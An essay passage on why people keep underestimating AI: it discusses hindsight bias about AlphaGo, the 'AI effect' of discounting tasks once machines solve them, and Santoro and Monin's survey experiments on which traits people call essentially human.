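If they do misremember, this could help explain why AI keeps surprising people. In the abstract of *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff warns that seeing the past as unsurprising may lead to many surprises in the future. Someone who wrongly remembers expecting AlphaGo to win sees no reason to change how they make forecasts, so their next one may be just as wrong. Hindsight bias can't produce the belief that AI will stop at human level, but it could help that belief persist by making people forget the times it proved wrong.

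The same bias makes it easy to think now that the people who predicted a Lee win in 2016 were foolish. They had five games to go on, in which professionals had found real mistakes, and no way of knowing what DeepMind had done since.

### When a solved task stops counting as intelligent

People can also keep an expectation by changing what counts as evidence against it. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) describes the "AI effect", in which people assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, then decide that it doesn't once a machine succeeds. Turing had similarly observed that we are less tempted to see intelligence in a machine when we can explain and predict what it does, so he wanted judges for his test who were not experts on machines.

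Chess is the usual example. According to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), people considered it a good measure of intelligence until programs won by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and then largely stopped doing so. Arithmetic was prominent in intelligence tests in the 1930s and lost that place partly because of calculating machines, according to *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025). In October 2026, Wu noticed a similar reaction from some mathematicians, who claimed that the problems OpenAI had solved in their fields weren't so important after all.

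Giving up a test every time a machine passes it would protect the ceiling belief from evidence, just as dismissing every success as a trick would, but giving up a test isn't always an evasion. People chose chess as a test because they assumed that playing it well required a general ability to reason. When Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do nothing else, they learned that it didn't. One way to tell such learning from an excuse is to apply the new standard to people as well. For example, anyone who says that finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes no intelligence would have to say the same about the work of the mathematicians who spent their careers looking for one.

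The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people talking about AlphaGo's victories often became defensive and turned to what AI still couldn't do. To study this reaction, they listed 20 human traits (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). AI shared ten to some degree, such as using logic, remembering and computing. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. In a first survey, 200 people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 traits, even computation, but the gap was much smaller for the shared ones.

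About 800 people then read an article, either on the revolution in AI or on the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential than those who had read about trees. In later experiments, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. Santoro and Monin say in their summary for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, that nearly 5,000 people took part in the four experiments.

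Trees were a sensible comparison because a tree can't use logic or fall in love, so thinking about trees gives nobody a reason to favour one half of the list over the other. AI does give people such a reason, but it may not be a defensive one. Someone who has just read about machines that use logic, and is then asked what makes us human, may name the things that set us apart from machines. The experiments can't fully separate this from motivated reasoning.

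Santoro and Monin also expected people to see the traits that AI shares as less essential, but this didn't happen. Readers of the AI article considered logic and language just as essential to being human as the other participants did. This counts against the idea that people drop an ability from the standard as soon as a machine has it. But Santoro and Monin asked about being human, not about intelligence, and a person could think that love is essential to being human and has little to do with intelligence.

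The participants took part before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people, and nobody asked them how capable AI would become. People can care more about humour and love without believing that there is a limit on what machines can do. Those priorities might even help them accept a machine that proves better theorems than any human.
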